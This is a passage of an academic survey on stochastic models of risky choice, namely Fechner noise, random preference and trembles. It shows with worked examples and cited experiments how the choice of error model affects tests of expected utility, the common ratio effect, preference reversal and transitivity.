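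Wilcox traces the problem to what "more risk averse" means in expected utility theory. The standard definition, from John Pratt in 1964, orders people by ratios of utility differences. It implies nothing about the size of those differences, which the Fechner model uses.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that the usual models of risky choice can go wrong in this way. Their 2015 working version proves that this happens for every pair of lotteries in which people with low r prefer the riskier option and people with high r prefer the safer one. At some level of r the person prefers the safer lottery, so she chooses the riskier one less than half the time. As r goes to infinity, the utilities of both lotteries go to zero, the gap between them vanishes, and the probability of choosing the riskier one returns to one half, so it must rise over some range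 of r. The same proof covers the other common family of utility functions, in which aversion to risk depends on absolute sums of money.

This can happen at quite ordinary levels of risk aversion. In one of their examples, people choose between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. People with r above 0.19 prefer the $5, but from about r = 0.75 upwards, the model predicts that more risk-averse people choose the gamble more often. Two values of r can therefore explain the same choice frequency, and the estimate of r has a ceiling however cautious the person is.

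Apesteguia and Ballester also re-estimated risk aversion for 253 people from an earlier experiment. The standard model gave r = 0.66, and a model that puts the noise in r itself gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. They think the standard model's estimates are too low. The comparison can't prove this because the true values are unknown, but the two models differ more for the most risk-averse people, as their theory predicts.

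### Two attempts at repair

Wilcox's remedy, contextual utility, divides the utility gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes in the pair:

p(a,b) = F((u(a) − u(b)) / (s × (u(best) − u(worst)))).

Only a ratio of utility differences now matters, so the shrinkage in the utility numbers cancels out. In the example, the gap is 39 per cent of the range at r = 2 and 47 per cent at r = 3. If we choose s so that the first person takes the 50 on 97 per cent of occasions, the second takes it on 98.6 per cent. Wilcox found that contextual utility explained Hey and Orme's data better than models based on plain utility differences, and that its advantage was greatest when he used the fitted models to predict choices.

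Because the amount of noise now depends on the outcomes on offer, the repaired model no longer guarantees strong stochastic transitivity across pairs with different outcomes. It removes the reversal for pairs with three possible outcomes, but Apesteguia and Ballester show that the reversal can remain when there are more. The model also reproduces only half of the pattern that Butler and colleagues found. When the bets are compared with certain sums, the range is £0 to £40 for the long shot and £0 to £10 for the safer bets, so the model makes the long shot noisier, as they found. When the bets are compared with the £60 lotteries, the range is £0 to £60 for every bet, so the model cannot reverse the order of the slopes.

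We could also stop assuming that everyone is equally noisy, and estimate a smaller s for people with high r because their utility numbers are small. In the example, a noise scale of 0.0005 for the person with r = 3 would make her take the sure 50 on 99 per cent of occasions, more often than the person with r = 2. But if we multiply all the sums by ten, the utility gap falls to a tenth of its former size at r = 2 and to a hundredth at r = 3. The less risk-averse person then takes the sure 500 on 59 per cent of occasions and the more risk-averse person on 51 per cent, so the reversal returns.

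*Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) proves that this is unavoidable with the usual utility functions. In its example, Anne has r = 0.8, while Bob has r = 0.3 and noise with twice the variance. Offered $8 for sure or an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the sure amount 60 per cent of the time and Bob 57 per cent. When all the amounts triple, Anne takes the sure amount 62 per cent of the time and Bob 65 per cent. Tripling the stakes multiplies a utility gap by 3^(1−r), which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob. An analyst who had seen only the larger stakes, where Bob takes the sure amount more often, would still conclude that Bob was less risk-averse than Anne.

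The theorem covers any two people with different values of r and any two smooth, increasing noise functions. Its proof finds stakes at which Bob's utility gap is larger than Anne's by whatever factor is needed, then mixes the risky lottery with the safe one, which shrinks both gaps by the same proportion. Every smooth F is almost a straight line near zero, so when the gaps are tiny the shape of the noise hardly matters, and Bob, whose gap is larger, chooses his preferred lottery more reliably. Sung and Wincelberg extend the result to noise that differs from one pair of lotteries to another, as long as similar pairs have similar noise. Since they prove only that some pair of lotteries produces a reversal, a researcher who works with a narrow range of stakes may never encounter one. The theorem is a bigger problem for anyone who uses estimates from small stakes to predict choices over large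 ones.

According to Sung and Wincelberg, Keffert and Schweizer consider the standard too restrictive because it rules out reversals for every pair of a safer and a riskier lottery, and they propose a weaker requirement. Sung and Wincelberg would keep the standard and change the utility function, for example to a mixture of two usual functions. With the changed function, a more risk-averse person can still choose the riskier lottery more often, but only if her choices are also noisier. Apesteguia and Ballester keep the usual functions and move the noise into r, which makes theirs a random preference model.

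## The random preference model: a different coherent preference each time

A random preference model replaces the chooser's single preference with a collection of them. On each occasion she draws one complete preference order from a fixed probability distribution and takes the available option that it ranks highest. She makes no slips, and the next time she chooses she draws again. Suppose there are three options and three orders she might draw:

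- a, then b, then c, with probability 0.5
- a, then c, then b, with probability 0.2
- b, then c, then a, with probability 0.3

She chooses a over b whenever she draws an order that begins with a, so p(a,b) = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. In general,

p(a,b) = the total probability of the orders that rank a above b.

If some orders rank a and b equally, she picks between a and b at random when she draws one of those orders, so Braga adds half of their probability. The same draw determines her choice from a larger menu. When all three options are available, she takes a 70 per cent of the time, b 30 per cent and c never, although she would choose c over b one time in five from just those two.

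Since she draws a new preference order for every choice, she switches between a and b on 42 per cent of repetitions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Her choices on different occasions can also conflict, because they may follow different orders. Even her majority choices can form a cycle, although the triangle inequality limits her choice probabilities. If she kept one order for the whole session, she would never switch. A population in which 70 per cent of people always prefer a to b would produce the same overall frequencies as this one person, so an experimenter needs repeated choices from the same people to tell the two apart.

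The idea of drawing whole preference orders at random goes back to Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959). Becker, DeGroot and Marschak applied it to gambles in 1963 by restricting the draw to orders that obey expected utility theory, which amounts to drawing a utility function. In 1995 Loomes and Sugden extended it to core theories other than expected utility. The core theory determines which orders can be drawn, and the probabilities attached to them describe the individual.

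### Drawing a level of risk aversion

Consider again the choice between 50 for sure and an even chance of 100 or 10, with the utility function x^(1−r)/(1−r). This time r varies from one occasion to the next, and any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. At r = 0 the gamble is worth 55 to her and she takes it. At r = 1 it is worth only 31.6 and she takes the 50. Somewhere in between is a threshold, r*, at which the two are equally good:

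50^(1−r*) = ½ × 100^(1−r*) + ½ × 10^(1−r*).

The solution is r* = 0.22. She takes the 50 whenever she draws a value above 0.22, which happens 78 per cent of the time, so p(safe) = 0.78. For any other distribution, p(safe) is the share of values above 0.22. The threshold depends only on the two options, not on the person.

| Sure sum | Threshold r* | How often she takes the sure sum |
|---|---|---|
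| 35 | 0.85 | 15% |
| 40 | 0.64 | 36% |
| 45 | 0.43 | 57% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 78% |
| 55 | 0 | 100% |

The frequency rises gradually, as it did for Mosteller and Nogee's subject. A Fechner model predicts the same, so we can't tell from a gradual curve whether the noise is in the utilities or in the preferences.

This model also avoids the reversal in which a more risk-averse person takes the riskier gamble more often. Apesteguia and Ballester (2014) explain why in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion*. Suppose two people's values of r vary in the same way around different averages. Any deviation from the average that makes the more risk-averse person prefer the riskier gamble also makes the other person prefer it, so the more risk-averse person can't choose it more often. For instance, someone whose r varied between 1 and 2 would take the sure 50 every time.

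### What all the orders have in common

If every order in the collection ranks a above b, then p(a,b) = 1. Choices therefore never violate an axiom that concerns a single pair of options and that all the orders obey. Dominance is the main example, as in the five-cent lotteries.

A similar argument applies to pairs of problems. Suppose the core theory implies that anyone who prefers the safer lottery in either of two problems must also prefer it in the other. The same preference orders then favour the safer lottery in both problems, so its choice probability must be the same in both, whatever the distribution of preferences. Wilcox calls this property "seductive" because an experimenter can test the core theory by comparing two proportions, without estimating anyone's utilities.

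Closeness in average utility also therefore has no effect of its own. Only the proportion of orders on each side matters, and an order that barely favours the safer lottery counts as much as one that strongly favours it. If all the sums in the example are multiplied by ten, the choice is between 500 for sure and an even chance of 1,000 or 100. With this utility function the threshold is still 0.22, and she still takes the sure sum 78 per cent of the time. In a Fechner model with a fixed r of 0.5, a logistic F and a noise scale of 1, by contrast, the utility gap grows from 0.98 to 3.10, so she takes the sure sum 73 per cent of the time at the lower stakes and 96 per cent at the higher.

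The evidence on closeness is mixed. Wilcox examined 16 pairs of lotteries from a 2001 experiment by John Hey. Both lotteries in a pair had the same average payoff, but one was more spread out. Under expected utility, someone whose utility function bends downwards throughout always prefers the narrower lottery, and someone whose function bends upwards throughout always prefers the wider one. If people draw only functions of these two kinds, they should choose the narrower lottery equally often in every pair. The proportions differed clearly between pairs and generally rose with the utility gap, as a Fechner model predicts. But *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva that found no significant relationship between the estimated gap in expected utility and how often people switched.

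### Why researchers nearly always add a tremble

If the draws are independent, the likelihood of a set of choices is the product of their separate probabilities. If the model gives any one of those choices a probability of zero, the whole product is zero, however well the model predicts the rest. *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden, 1998) reports an experiment in which 13 of 920 choices were dominated. Those 13 choices are enough to rule out the pure model for the people who made them. The paper finds that the Fechner model fails too, because it predicts too many dominated choices.

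The usual remedy is to give the person a small tremble probability w. Her probability of choosing a becomes

(1 − w) × (total probability of the orders that rank a above b) + w/2.

She now takes a dominated option with probability w/2. The 13 violations are 1.4 per cent of 920, so w is about 0.03. Trembles this rare would make people switch on less than 3 per cent of repeated problems, so changes of preference would have to account for nearly all of the 18.4 per cent switching rate on the ordinary pairs.

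Loomes, Sugden and Peter Moffatt argued in 2002 that the low rate of dominance violations favours random preference. Wilcox is unpersuaded, because any model that already has a tremble can include a rule that people take a dominated option only when they tremble, without an extra parameter. He also thinks the rule makes psychological sense, since people can notice that one lottery is better in every respect before they try the harder task of weighing prizes against probabilities. With this rule, a Fechner model predicts the low rate of violations just as well when dominance is obvious. Neither model explains choices between Birnbaum's disguised lotteries, because even someone who trembled every time would choose the dominated one only half the time.

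A researcher could instead add Fechner noise to the random preferences. Bhatia and Loomes (2016), in *Noisy Parameters in Risky Choice*, consider both kinds of noise necessary, but show that combining them makes majority choices an unreliable guide to preference. In their example, a person chooses between $5 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Her utility for x dollars is x^α, and α is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 for each choice. She prefers the sure $5 whenever α is below 1, which is 60 per cent of the time. But when logistic noise is added to the utilities, she chooses the gamble more than half the time. This happens because the utility gaps in favour of the $5 are small, so the noise often reverses those preferences, while the gaps in favour of the gamble are large and the noise seldom reverses them. A tremble never reverses a majority.

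### Two meanings of "random utility"

The name "random utility" is confusing because researchers use it for both the Fechner model and random preference. Under the technical definition, which Webb and colleagues trace to Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, each option's utility varies randomly and the chooser takes the option whose utility is highest at the time. Both models satisfy this definition. Applied economists therefore count independent noise added to each option as random utility, but theorists often do not, because such noise leads to violations of the axioms that the utilities are supposed to obey. Apesteguia and Ballester use "random utility" only for models with independent noise on each option and contrast them with random preference.

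The models differ in how the utilities of the options vary together. With independent noise, a lottery can seem unusually good while a nearly identical one seems unusually bad. For choices between two options, independent noise gives a Fechner model. In the random preference model, the person draws a whole utility function and applies it to every lottery on the menu, so similar lotteries gain and lose value together. If we add a slightly better copy of the risky lottery to the menu, the safe lottery's share therefore stays close to a half and the better copy takes the rest. Under the ratio rule, the safe lottery's share falls to about a third.

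The two models also predict different amounts of variation in people's valuations. Loomes and colleagues asked people to value lotteries in two ways, six times each. People named the sure sum that was as good as the lottery in one task, and the equally good probability of winning €120 in the other. Two of the lotteries were a 25 per cent chance of €84 and an 80 per cent chance of €22. The table shows what someone would answer if she drew r = 0 on one occasion and r = 0.5 on another.

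| Lottery and task | Answer at r = 0 | Answer at r = 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of €84, as a sure sum | €21.00 | €5.25 | €15.75 |
| 80% chance of €22, as a sure sum | €17.60 | €14.08 | €3.52 |
| 25% chance of €84, as a chance of €120 | 17.5% | 20.9% | 3.4 points |
| 80% chance of €22, as a chance of €120 | 14.7% | 34.3% | 19.6 points |

Her sure sums vary more for the long shot, but her probabilities vary more for the safer lottery. A change in risk aversion has little effect on the comparison between a safe lottery and a sure sum, or between two long shots, because the options in each comparison are about equally risky. Under a Fechner model, if the long shot is the noisier lottery, its valuations should vary more in both tasks. Loomes and colleagues concluded that their data cast serious doubt on the Fechner model and that random preference might be more suitable.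 But they also found violations of transitivity that they thought no account of error could explain.

Random preference would also explain why the order of the slopes reversed in the experiment by Butler and colleagues. When people choose between a bet and a series of sure sums, the curve of their choices is flatter if the bet's value in money varies more. The long shot should therefore have the flatter curve against sure sums, and the safer bets should have the flatter curves against small chances of £60.

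### Variation without mistakes

In a Fechner model, someone who chooses the option with the lower utility has made a mistake by her own standards, but in a pure random preference model she always chooses the option she prefers at the time. Loomes and colleagues describe the different preference orders as states of mind. A person may feel optimistic or impulsive on one occasion and think more about what she could lose on another.

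If this is right, there is no single true preference for a researcher to recover. Only the distribution over preference orders is stable, and a majority of choices for a shows only that most of the orders rank a above b. Conflicting choices also need not involve an error. Savage came to see one of his two answers to Allais's problems as a mistake, but under random preference they could have come from two coherent utility functions, drawn a few minutes apart. Such changes could still cost him money. A person who pays a small fee to exchange a for b today, and another to change back tomorrow, follows a coherent preference both times but ends up with a again, having paid two fees.

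Whether tastes really vary from minute to minute is a psychological question, and different causes of variation suit different models. Bhatia and Loomes think that fluctuating attention, imperfect recall and cues from the surroundings are better described as changes in preference. They would treat complicated problems, low motivation and interference from earlier decisions as added noise. Webb and colleagues find some support for both models in neuroscience, since randomness affects how the brain perceives options as well as how it compares them and carries out the choice.

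### Does a rich enough distribution explain everything?

One can object that the model is too flexible. Five lotteries can be ranked in 120 ways, so a researcher who can assign any probability to each ranking has 119 free parameters to explain only ten pairwise choice probabilities. For any single pair in which neither lottery dominates, some distribution over rankings will reproduce whatever frequency the experimenter observes.

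But the same distribution has to explain every choice the person makes, and no distribution can produce certain patterns. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, worked out exactly which patterns are possible when every order obeys expected utility theory. Apart from a technical continuity condition, there are three requirements:

- Adding lotteries to a menu never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.
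- Mixing every lottery on the menu with the same other lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.
- A lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu is never chosen.

The last requirement holds because the expected utility of a mixture is an average of the utilities of its parts, so it can't exceed the highest of them. (The result excludes ties.) A set of choice probabilities comes from some distribution of utility functions if and only if it meets all the conditions.

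Researchers usually restrict the distribution further. If only a person's r varies from one occasion to the next, the thresholds in the earlier example put the choice probabilities in a fixed order. Whatever the distribution of r, nobody can choose a sure 45 over a gamble more often than a sure 50 over the same gamble. Even a more flexible model is hard to apply. Hey and Orme's experiment used four prizes, three at a time, giving four possible sets. Once a researcher has chosen how the utilities vary together for two of these sets, the distribution for the others follows. Wilcox could find a convenient family of distributions for only three of the four, and had to leave out a quarter of the choices.

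In an early experiment, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak tested the prediction about mixtures by giving people specially designed sets of three lotteries. According to Wilcox, about 30 per cent of all choices violated the prediction. That is far too many to be occasional trembles, but about what a Fechner model would predict, because the mixture's utility lies between the other two and noise will sometimes make it the top choice. A defender of random preference can respond by changing the core theory. Under rank-dependent utility, in which people distort probabilities before using them to weight outcomes, someone may genuinely prefer a mixture to both of its parts. Wilcox accepts this reply, so the result counts only against the combination of random preference and expected utility.

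## How the assumed error changes the verdict on expected utility

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the best-known example of the common ratio effect in 1979. They gave people two problems:

- 3,000 for sure, or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000
- a 25 per cent chance of 3,000, or a 20 per cent chance of 4,000

The lower problem is the upper one with both winning probabilities divided by four. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 80 per cent of subjects took the sure 3,000 in the upper problem, but 65 per cent took the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 in the lower one.

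Expected utility theory does not allow a person to prefer both of these options. Let the utility of winning nothing be zero. She prefers the sure 3,000 if

u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000),

and she prefers the 25 per cent chance of 3,000 if

0.25 u(3,000) > 0.20 u(4,000).

The lower inequality is the upper one divided by four, so she must prefer the safer option in both problems or the riskier option in both.

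### One chooser, three kinds of error

Suppose a person obeys expected utility theory and takes the sure 3,000 on 82 per cent of occasions. All three specifications can explain this figure, but they predict different behaviour in the scaled-down problem.

In a Fechner model with a logistic function, if she takes the sure sum 82 per cent of the time, its utility advantage is 1.5 times the noise scale. Dividing both winning probabilities by four also divides the advantage by four, to 0.375 times the noise scale, which stays the same. She therefore takes the safer option only 59 per cent of the time. In a tremble model, her error rate is 18 per cent in both problems, so she takes the safer option 82 per cent of the time in each. A random preference model also gives 82 per cent in both, because the same utility functions favour the safer option in each problem.

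If her two answers are independent, they form these pairs:

| | Fechner | Tremble | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the sure 3,000 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Takes the 25% chance of 3,000 | 59% | 82% | 82% |
| Safe, then risky | 33% | 15% | 15% |
| Risky, then safe | 11% | 15% | 15% |

Under the Fechner model, someone who always prefers the safer option still makes the famous pair of choices from Kahneman and Tversky's experiments three times as often as the opposite pair. An experimenter who finds this imbalance in a large sample has to reject expected utility theory if he assumes trembles or random preferences, but has no reason to reject it if he assumes Fechner noise.

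The imbalance adds no information beyond the two choice shares. Subjects who take both the sure 3,000 and the safer option in the scaled-down problem count equally towards both shares. The fall in the safer option's share therefore always equals the excess of safe-then-risky pairs over risky-then-safe pairs, whether or not the answers are independent. In Kahneman and Tversky's figures, this share fell from 80 to 35 per cent, so at least 45 per cent of the subjects must have given a safe-then-risky pair.

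Echenique and Tserenjigmid think that random preference is the right way to make expected utility theory probabilistic. They argue that a model with independent noise on each lottery violates the independence axiom by assumption. This is a good argument if the noise represents changes in taste. But if it represents slips in weighing the options, a defender of the Fechner model can reply that the slips need not obey the axiom as long as the underlying preferences do.

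### What Fechner noise cannot do

A quarter of her advantage for the safer option is still positive, so Fechner noise can bring an expected utility maximiser's probability of choosing that option down towards one half, but not below it. Someone who usually takes the sure 3,000 in one problem and the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 in the other therefore contradicts expected utility theory under the Fechner model. She also contradicts it under the other two models, which require equal choice probabilities in the two problems.

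This suggests a more cautious test, which checks only whether the safer option's share is on the same side of one half in both problems, not whether the two shares are equal. Echenique and Tserenjigmid call this the strong paired choice test and show that expected utility maximisers pass it under a wide range of error models. They point out that Kahneman and Tversky described their result as a change in the majority choice.

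But that was the majority choice of a group, which can change even when no member's own majority choice does. Suppose 60 per cent of people have a utility advantage of 2 for the safer option and 40 per cent have an advantage of −8, so they strongly prefer the riskier one. Suppose also that everyone obeys expected utility theory and has logistic noise with a scale of 1.

| | Advantage 2 (60% of people) | Advantage −8 (40% of people) | Whole group |
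|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the sure 3,000 | 88% | 0.03% | 53% |
| Takes the 25% chance of 3,000 | 62% | 12% | 42% |

Scaling down makes both kinds of people err more often. Errors increase more among the people who prefer the safer option because they started closer to indifference, so the group's majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one.

The same table could describe one person whose tastes vary, with an advantage of 2 on 60 per cent of occasions and −8 on the others. Her majority choice would then reverse, even though every preference she draws obeys the theory. Bhatia and Loomes warned about this combination of random preference and added noise. Even one person's reversed majority refutes the theory only if we can rule that combination out.

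Such mixtures can explain only a limited fall in safer choices. When people with Fechner noise obey expected utility theory, each of them takes the safer option at least half as often in the scaled-down problem as in the original. Those who prefer the safer option still take it more than half the time, and those who prefer the riskier one err more often than before, so they take the safer option more often. Since this holds for each person, and for each preference that a person might draw, it also holds for any mixture. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, 80 per cent took the safer option in the original problem, so at least 40 per cent should have taken it in the scaled-down one, but 35 per cent did. In a small experiment, that five-point shortfall could be due to sampling chance. With a logistic function the limit is tighter, because the share can fall by at most about 27 points, whatever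 the utility advantage, and theirs fell by 45.

### Varying the sure sum

Fechner noise also predicts that the common ratio effect should reverse if the experimenter lowers the sure sum far enough. If a person prefers the riskier option to the sure sum by 1.5, she takes the sure sum 18 per cent of the time and the safer option in the scaled-down problem 41 per cent of the time. Risky-then-safe pairs then outnumber safe-then-risky pairs by about three to one.

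Loomes and Pogrebna ran this test with 81 people. In the original problems, people chose between an 80 per cent chance of £40 and a sure sum, which ranged from £16 to £36 in steps of £2. In the scaled-down problems, they chose between a 20 per cent chance of £40 and a 25 per cent chance of one of the same sums. Everyone faced each problem four times, with other tasks in between, and some participants later played one of their choices for real money. The table gives the results for five of the sums.

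| Smaller prize | Took it for sure | Took a 25% chance of it |
|---|---|---|
| £16 | 21% | 7% |
| £20 | 33% | 13% |
| £26 | 48% | 16% |
| £30 | 72% | 25% |
| £36 | 94% | 47% |

The effect never reversed. When the sure sum was £16, most people preferred the gamble, so Fechner noise should have raised the safer option's share after the scaling, but it fell from 21 to 7 per cent. At all eleven sums, people took the safer option less than half as often in the scaled-down problem, though at £36 it was only just less than half. Expected utility maximisers with Fechner noise should not do that, whatever their mix of tastes.

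In the £30 problem, whose proportions are close to Kahneman and Tversky's, between 36 and 46 people in each of the four rounds gave a safe-then-risky pair, and only one or two gave the opposite pair.

Loomes and Pogrebna also estimated the sum at which each person was as likely to take one option as the other. Under expected utility theory, this sum should be the same in the original and scaled-down problems, whichever of the three error models is right. It was more than £2 higher in the scaled-down problems for 55 of the 81 people (at least £6 higher for 39 of them), more than £2 lower for four, and within £2 for 22. Four repetitions give only a rough estimate for each person, but the errors should have gone in both directions about equally often. People's answers were not clearly noisier in the scaled-down problems, where 29 people never changed an answer, compared with 24 in the original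 ones.

In another part of the experiment, 67 people made the same kind of choice at three levels of scaling. With a sure £20 against a 60 per cent chance of £40, 75 per cent of choices were safe. When Loomes and Pogrebna halved both probabilities, the figure rose to 80 per cent, and when they halved them again, it fell to 58 per cent. If most people prefer the safer option and differ little in taste, Fechner noise should lower its share at both steps. Prospect theory, the usual replacement for expected utility, does no better here, because with its standard probability weights most of the switching towards risk should come at the first halving. Loomes and Pogrebna suggest instead that people compare the probabilities by eye and choose the larger prize once the two look alike.

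### Valuations in place of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, came to a very different conclusion. They distinguish the common ratio effect, which is a pattern in choices, from a common ratio preference, which may or may not lie behind it. To look for the preference, they asked people for valuations. In terms of Kahneman and Tversky's problem, a participant would state two amounts:

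- the sum that, for sure, is as good as an 80 per cent chance of 4,000
- the sum that, with a 25 per cent chance of winning it, is as good as a 20 per cent chance of 4,000

Under expected utility theory the two amounts are equal. Someone with a common ratio preference states a larger amount in the scaled-down task.

Suppose a person's true answer to both questions is 2,800, and her stated answers are normally distributed around it. The standard deviation is 200 in the original task and 800 in the scaled-down one, where the same noise has four times the effect. When the smaller prize is 3,000, she chooses the safer option 84 per cent of the time in the original problem and 60 per cent in the scaled-down one, which looks like a common ratio effect. Her valuations average 2,800 in both tasks, and if the errors are independent, each valuation is equally likely to be the larger. Comparing the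 averages and comparing how often each valuation is larger both lead to the right verdict here, because the noise is symmetric and only its spread differs between the tasks.

McGranaghan and colleagues ran the experiment online with 900 participants and found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference, although individuals differed considerably. The same participants also made paired choices, which showed that noise can produce a common ratio effect even in people whose valuations reveal no such preference. Whether the effect appeared depended partly on how far people were from indifference, as the Fechner model predicts.

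The result also changes how to interpret the earlier experiments. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2023) collected 143 designs from 39 articles and found the usual effect in 59 per cent, no effect in 30 per cent and the reverse effect in 10.5 per cent. McGranaghan and colleagues worked out which pairs of choice shares a mixed population of expected utility maximisers could produce, assuming only that each person takes the option she prefers at least half the time. The results of most of the 143 designs fall within that range, which is very wide. It allows the safer option's share to fall by up to 50 points, so it includes even the 45-point fall that Kahneman and Tversky found.

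Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that a criterion this lenient would almost never detect a real violation. They simulated people who follow prospect theory in a problem where their true preferences reverse. The lenient criterion rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulated experiments, and the strong test rejected it in 9,727. When they applied the strong test to the 143 designs, the majority choice changed in the usual direction in 41 per cent of them and in the opposite direction in 7 per cent. In the choices McGranaghan and colleagues collected, both figures were 10 per cent.

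The 41 per cent is not a count of proven violations, because the test compares group majorities, and the majority in a group with mixed preferences can reverse without anyone violating expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that pooled data are informative only as far as people share preferences. But such mixtures should produce reversals in both directions, depending on who is closer to indifference, so the 41 to 7 split needs further explanation. The choice of problems may explain part of it. Most experimenters had used sure sums worth between 75 and 100 per cent of the gamble's average payoff (Kahneman and Tversky's was 94 per cent), while McGranaghan and colleagues used a much wider range. Echenique and Tserenjigmid found that a prospect theory chooser would reverse her preference in only 383 of 3,645 possible problems, all with sure sums worth between 80 and 120 per cent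 of that average.

They also object to comparing average valuations, which is safe only if people are risk-neutral. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of money, so that the 80 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth 2,560 to her, and noise moves her utility up or down by 3 units with equal probability. In the original task she states 2,265 or 2,873, which average 2,569. In the scaled-down task the noise is effectively 12 units, and she states 1,490 or 3,918, which average 2,704. She therefore seems to have a common ratio preference when she has none. But this bias makes the preference easier to find, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues didn't find one. Echenique and Tserenjigmid can obtain a bias in either direction, but only by letting the noise be larger in the original task than in the scaled-down one.

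The alternative is to count how often each valuation is larger, which requires the errors to be symmetric. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, doubt that they are. They agree that the older choice data could be noise, and they use response times to avoid assuming symmetry. Their method assumes that people decide faster when the difference in utility is larger. Suppose a person faces the same pair many times and, within any given time limit, chooses a on at least as many trials as b. Then every model in a broad class that fits both her choices and her response times must assign a at least as much utility as b, whatever the shape of the noise. If this condition fails, the method is inconclusive.

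The person with varying tastes shows why response times help. She takes the sure 3,000 on 53 per cent of occasions, but on the others she usually strongly prefers the gamble and takes it quickly. The gamble is therefore more common among her quick choices, so the condition fails and the method does not count her slight majority of sure choices as a preference for the sure sum.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 115 students make each choice 11 times. The method gave a verdict on about 89 per cent of the pairs that they used to test expected utility. Among the students with a verdict on both halves of a common ratio problem, these shares preferred the riskier option:

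| Common ratio problem | Original version | Scaled-down version |
|---|---|---|
| I | 9% | 61% |
| II | 12% | 65% |
| III | 14% | 52% |

Under expected utility theory, the two columns should match. A mismatch is hard to attribute to noise unless one rejects the assumed link between decision speed and strength of preference, and that link has a good deal of support in psychology.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Loomes and Pogrebna, like Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, found many individuals who violate expected utility theory in the kind of problem that Kahneman and Tversky chose. McGranaghan and colleagues found no general tendency in one direction over a wider range of problems, which does not imply that people obey the theory. A follow-up, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), reports that choices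 across the range of problems show regularities that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility can explain.

### Preference reversal as possible noise

Preference reversal, in which people choose a safe bet but put a higher price on a risky one, raises the same problem. Lichtenstein and Slovic's error model had separate error rates for choosing and pricing, and when they tested it they assumed that half of the people preferred each bet. This standard reversal and its opposite should then be equally common, and they rejected the model because they weren't. Braga points out that the model does not require an even split. When he estimated the split from the data, the best fit for the largest sample had 12 per cent of people preferring the safe bet, a 46 per cent error rate in choosing and no errors in pricing. Even then, the model failed in all three of Lichtenstein and Slovic's samples.

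Braga then tried random preference with expected utility theory, which can produce the imbalance without any errors. Suppose a person has five equally likely utility functions, under which the safe bet is worth £1, £2, £3, £4 and £5 and the risky bet is worth £1 less each time. She prefers the safe bet under all five, so she always chooses it. But she draws a new function for each price, so she may price the safe bet at £2 and the risky bet at £4. She prices the risky bet higher on 24 per cent of occasions, and all her reversals are standard ones because she never chooses the risky bet.

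More generally, someone who chooses the safe bet half the time may price it above the risky one as rarely as one time in eight. At that limit, she produces standard reversals 44 per cent of the time and opposite ones 6 per cent, a ratio of seven to one. But this requires very odd tastes. Half of her utility functions must make the safe bet worthless and the risky bet worth at least the safe bet's prize. The other half must spread the safe bet's value evenly between nothing and its full prize, with the risky bet always worth slightly less. Few people would value a 97 per cent chance of £8 at £1 on one occasion and £7 on the next.

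The usual way of measuring reversals also makes them look more lopsided than they are. Researchers often report standard reversals as a percentage of safe choices and opposite reversals as a percentage of risky choices. A person who chooses the safe bet 20 per cent of the time and, independently, prices it higher 20 per cent of the time produces each kind of reversal on 16 per cent of occasions. Yet her reported rates would be 80 per cent for standard reversals and 20 per cent for opposite ones. Braga argues that this casts doubt on conclusions drawn from such rates, including the famous 1979 conclusion that paying people for their decisions made preference reversal stronger.

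He concludes that random preference can reproduce the lopsided pattern only with distributions of taste that are hard to justify. Those distributions also fail to fit some later experiments, in which people repeated the tasks with feedback and the two kinds of reversal became about equally common. More ordinary distributions can explain that balanced pattern, so random preference is more believable for people who have practised the task than for the beginners in the classic experiments. The direction of the imbalance also depends on how people state their valuations. Butler and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which people valued each bet by naming an equally good chance of winning a larger fixed prize, and the opposite reversal was more common.

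## How the assumed error changes the verdict on transitivity

An experimenter who tests transitivity gives a person three pairs of options, a and b, b and c, and a and c, many times each. The result is three choice probabilities, and the axiom does not specify which combinations of probabilities are acceptable. Researchers have mainly used three conditions:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if she chooses a over b, and b over c, at least half the time, then she chooses a over c at least half the time.
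- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same condition, she chooses a over c at least as often as the larger of the other two probabilities.
- The triangle inequality: p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) is at most 1.

Each condition must hold for every labeling of the options. The weak condition requires only that a person's majority choices be transitive. The strong condition implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

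The triangle inequality follows from assuming that people choose by drawing transitive orders. We can score each order by adding one point if it ranks a above b, adding one if it ranks b above c, and subtracting one if it ranks a above c. An order that earns both points must also lose one because it is transitive, so no order scores more than 1. The choice probabilities are averages over the orders a person draws, so P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) is also at most 1.

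### Which specification implies which condition

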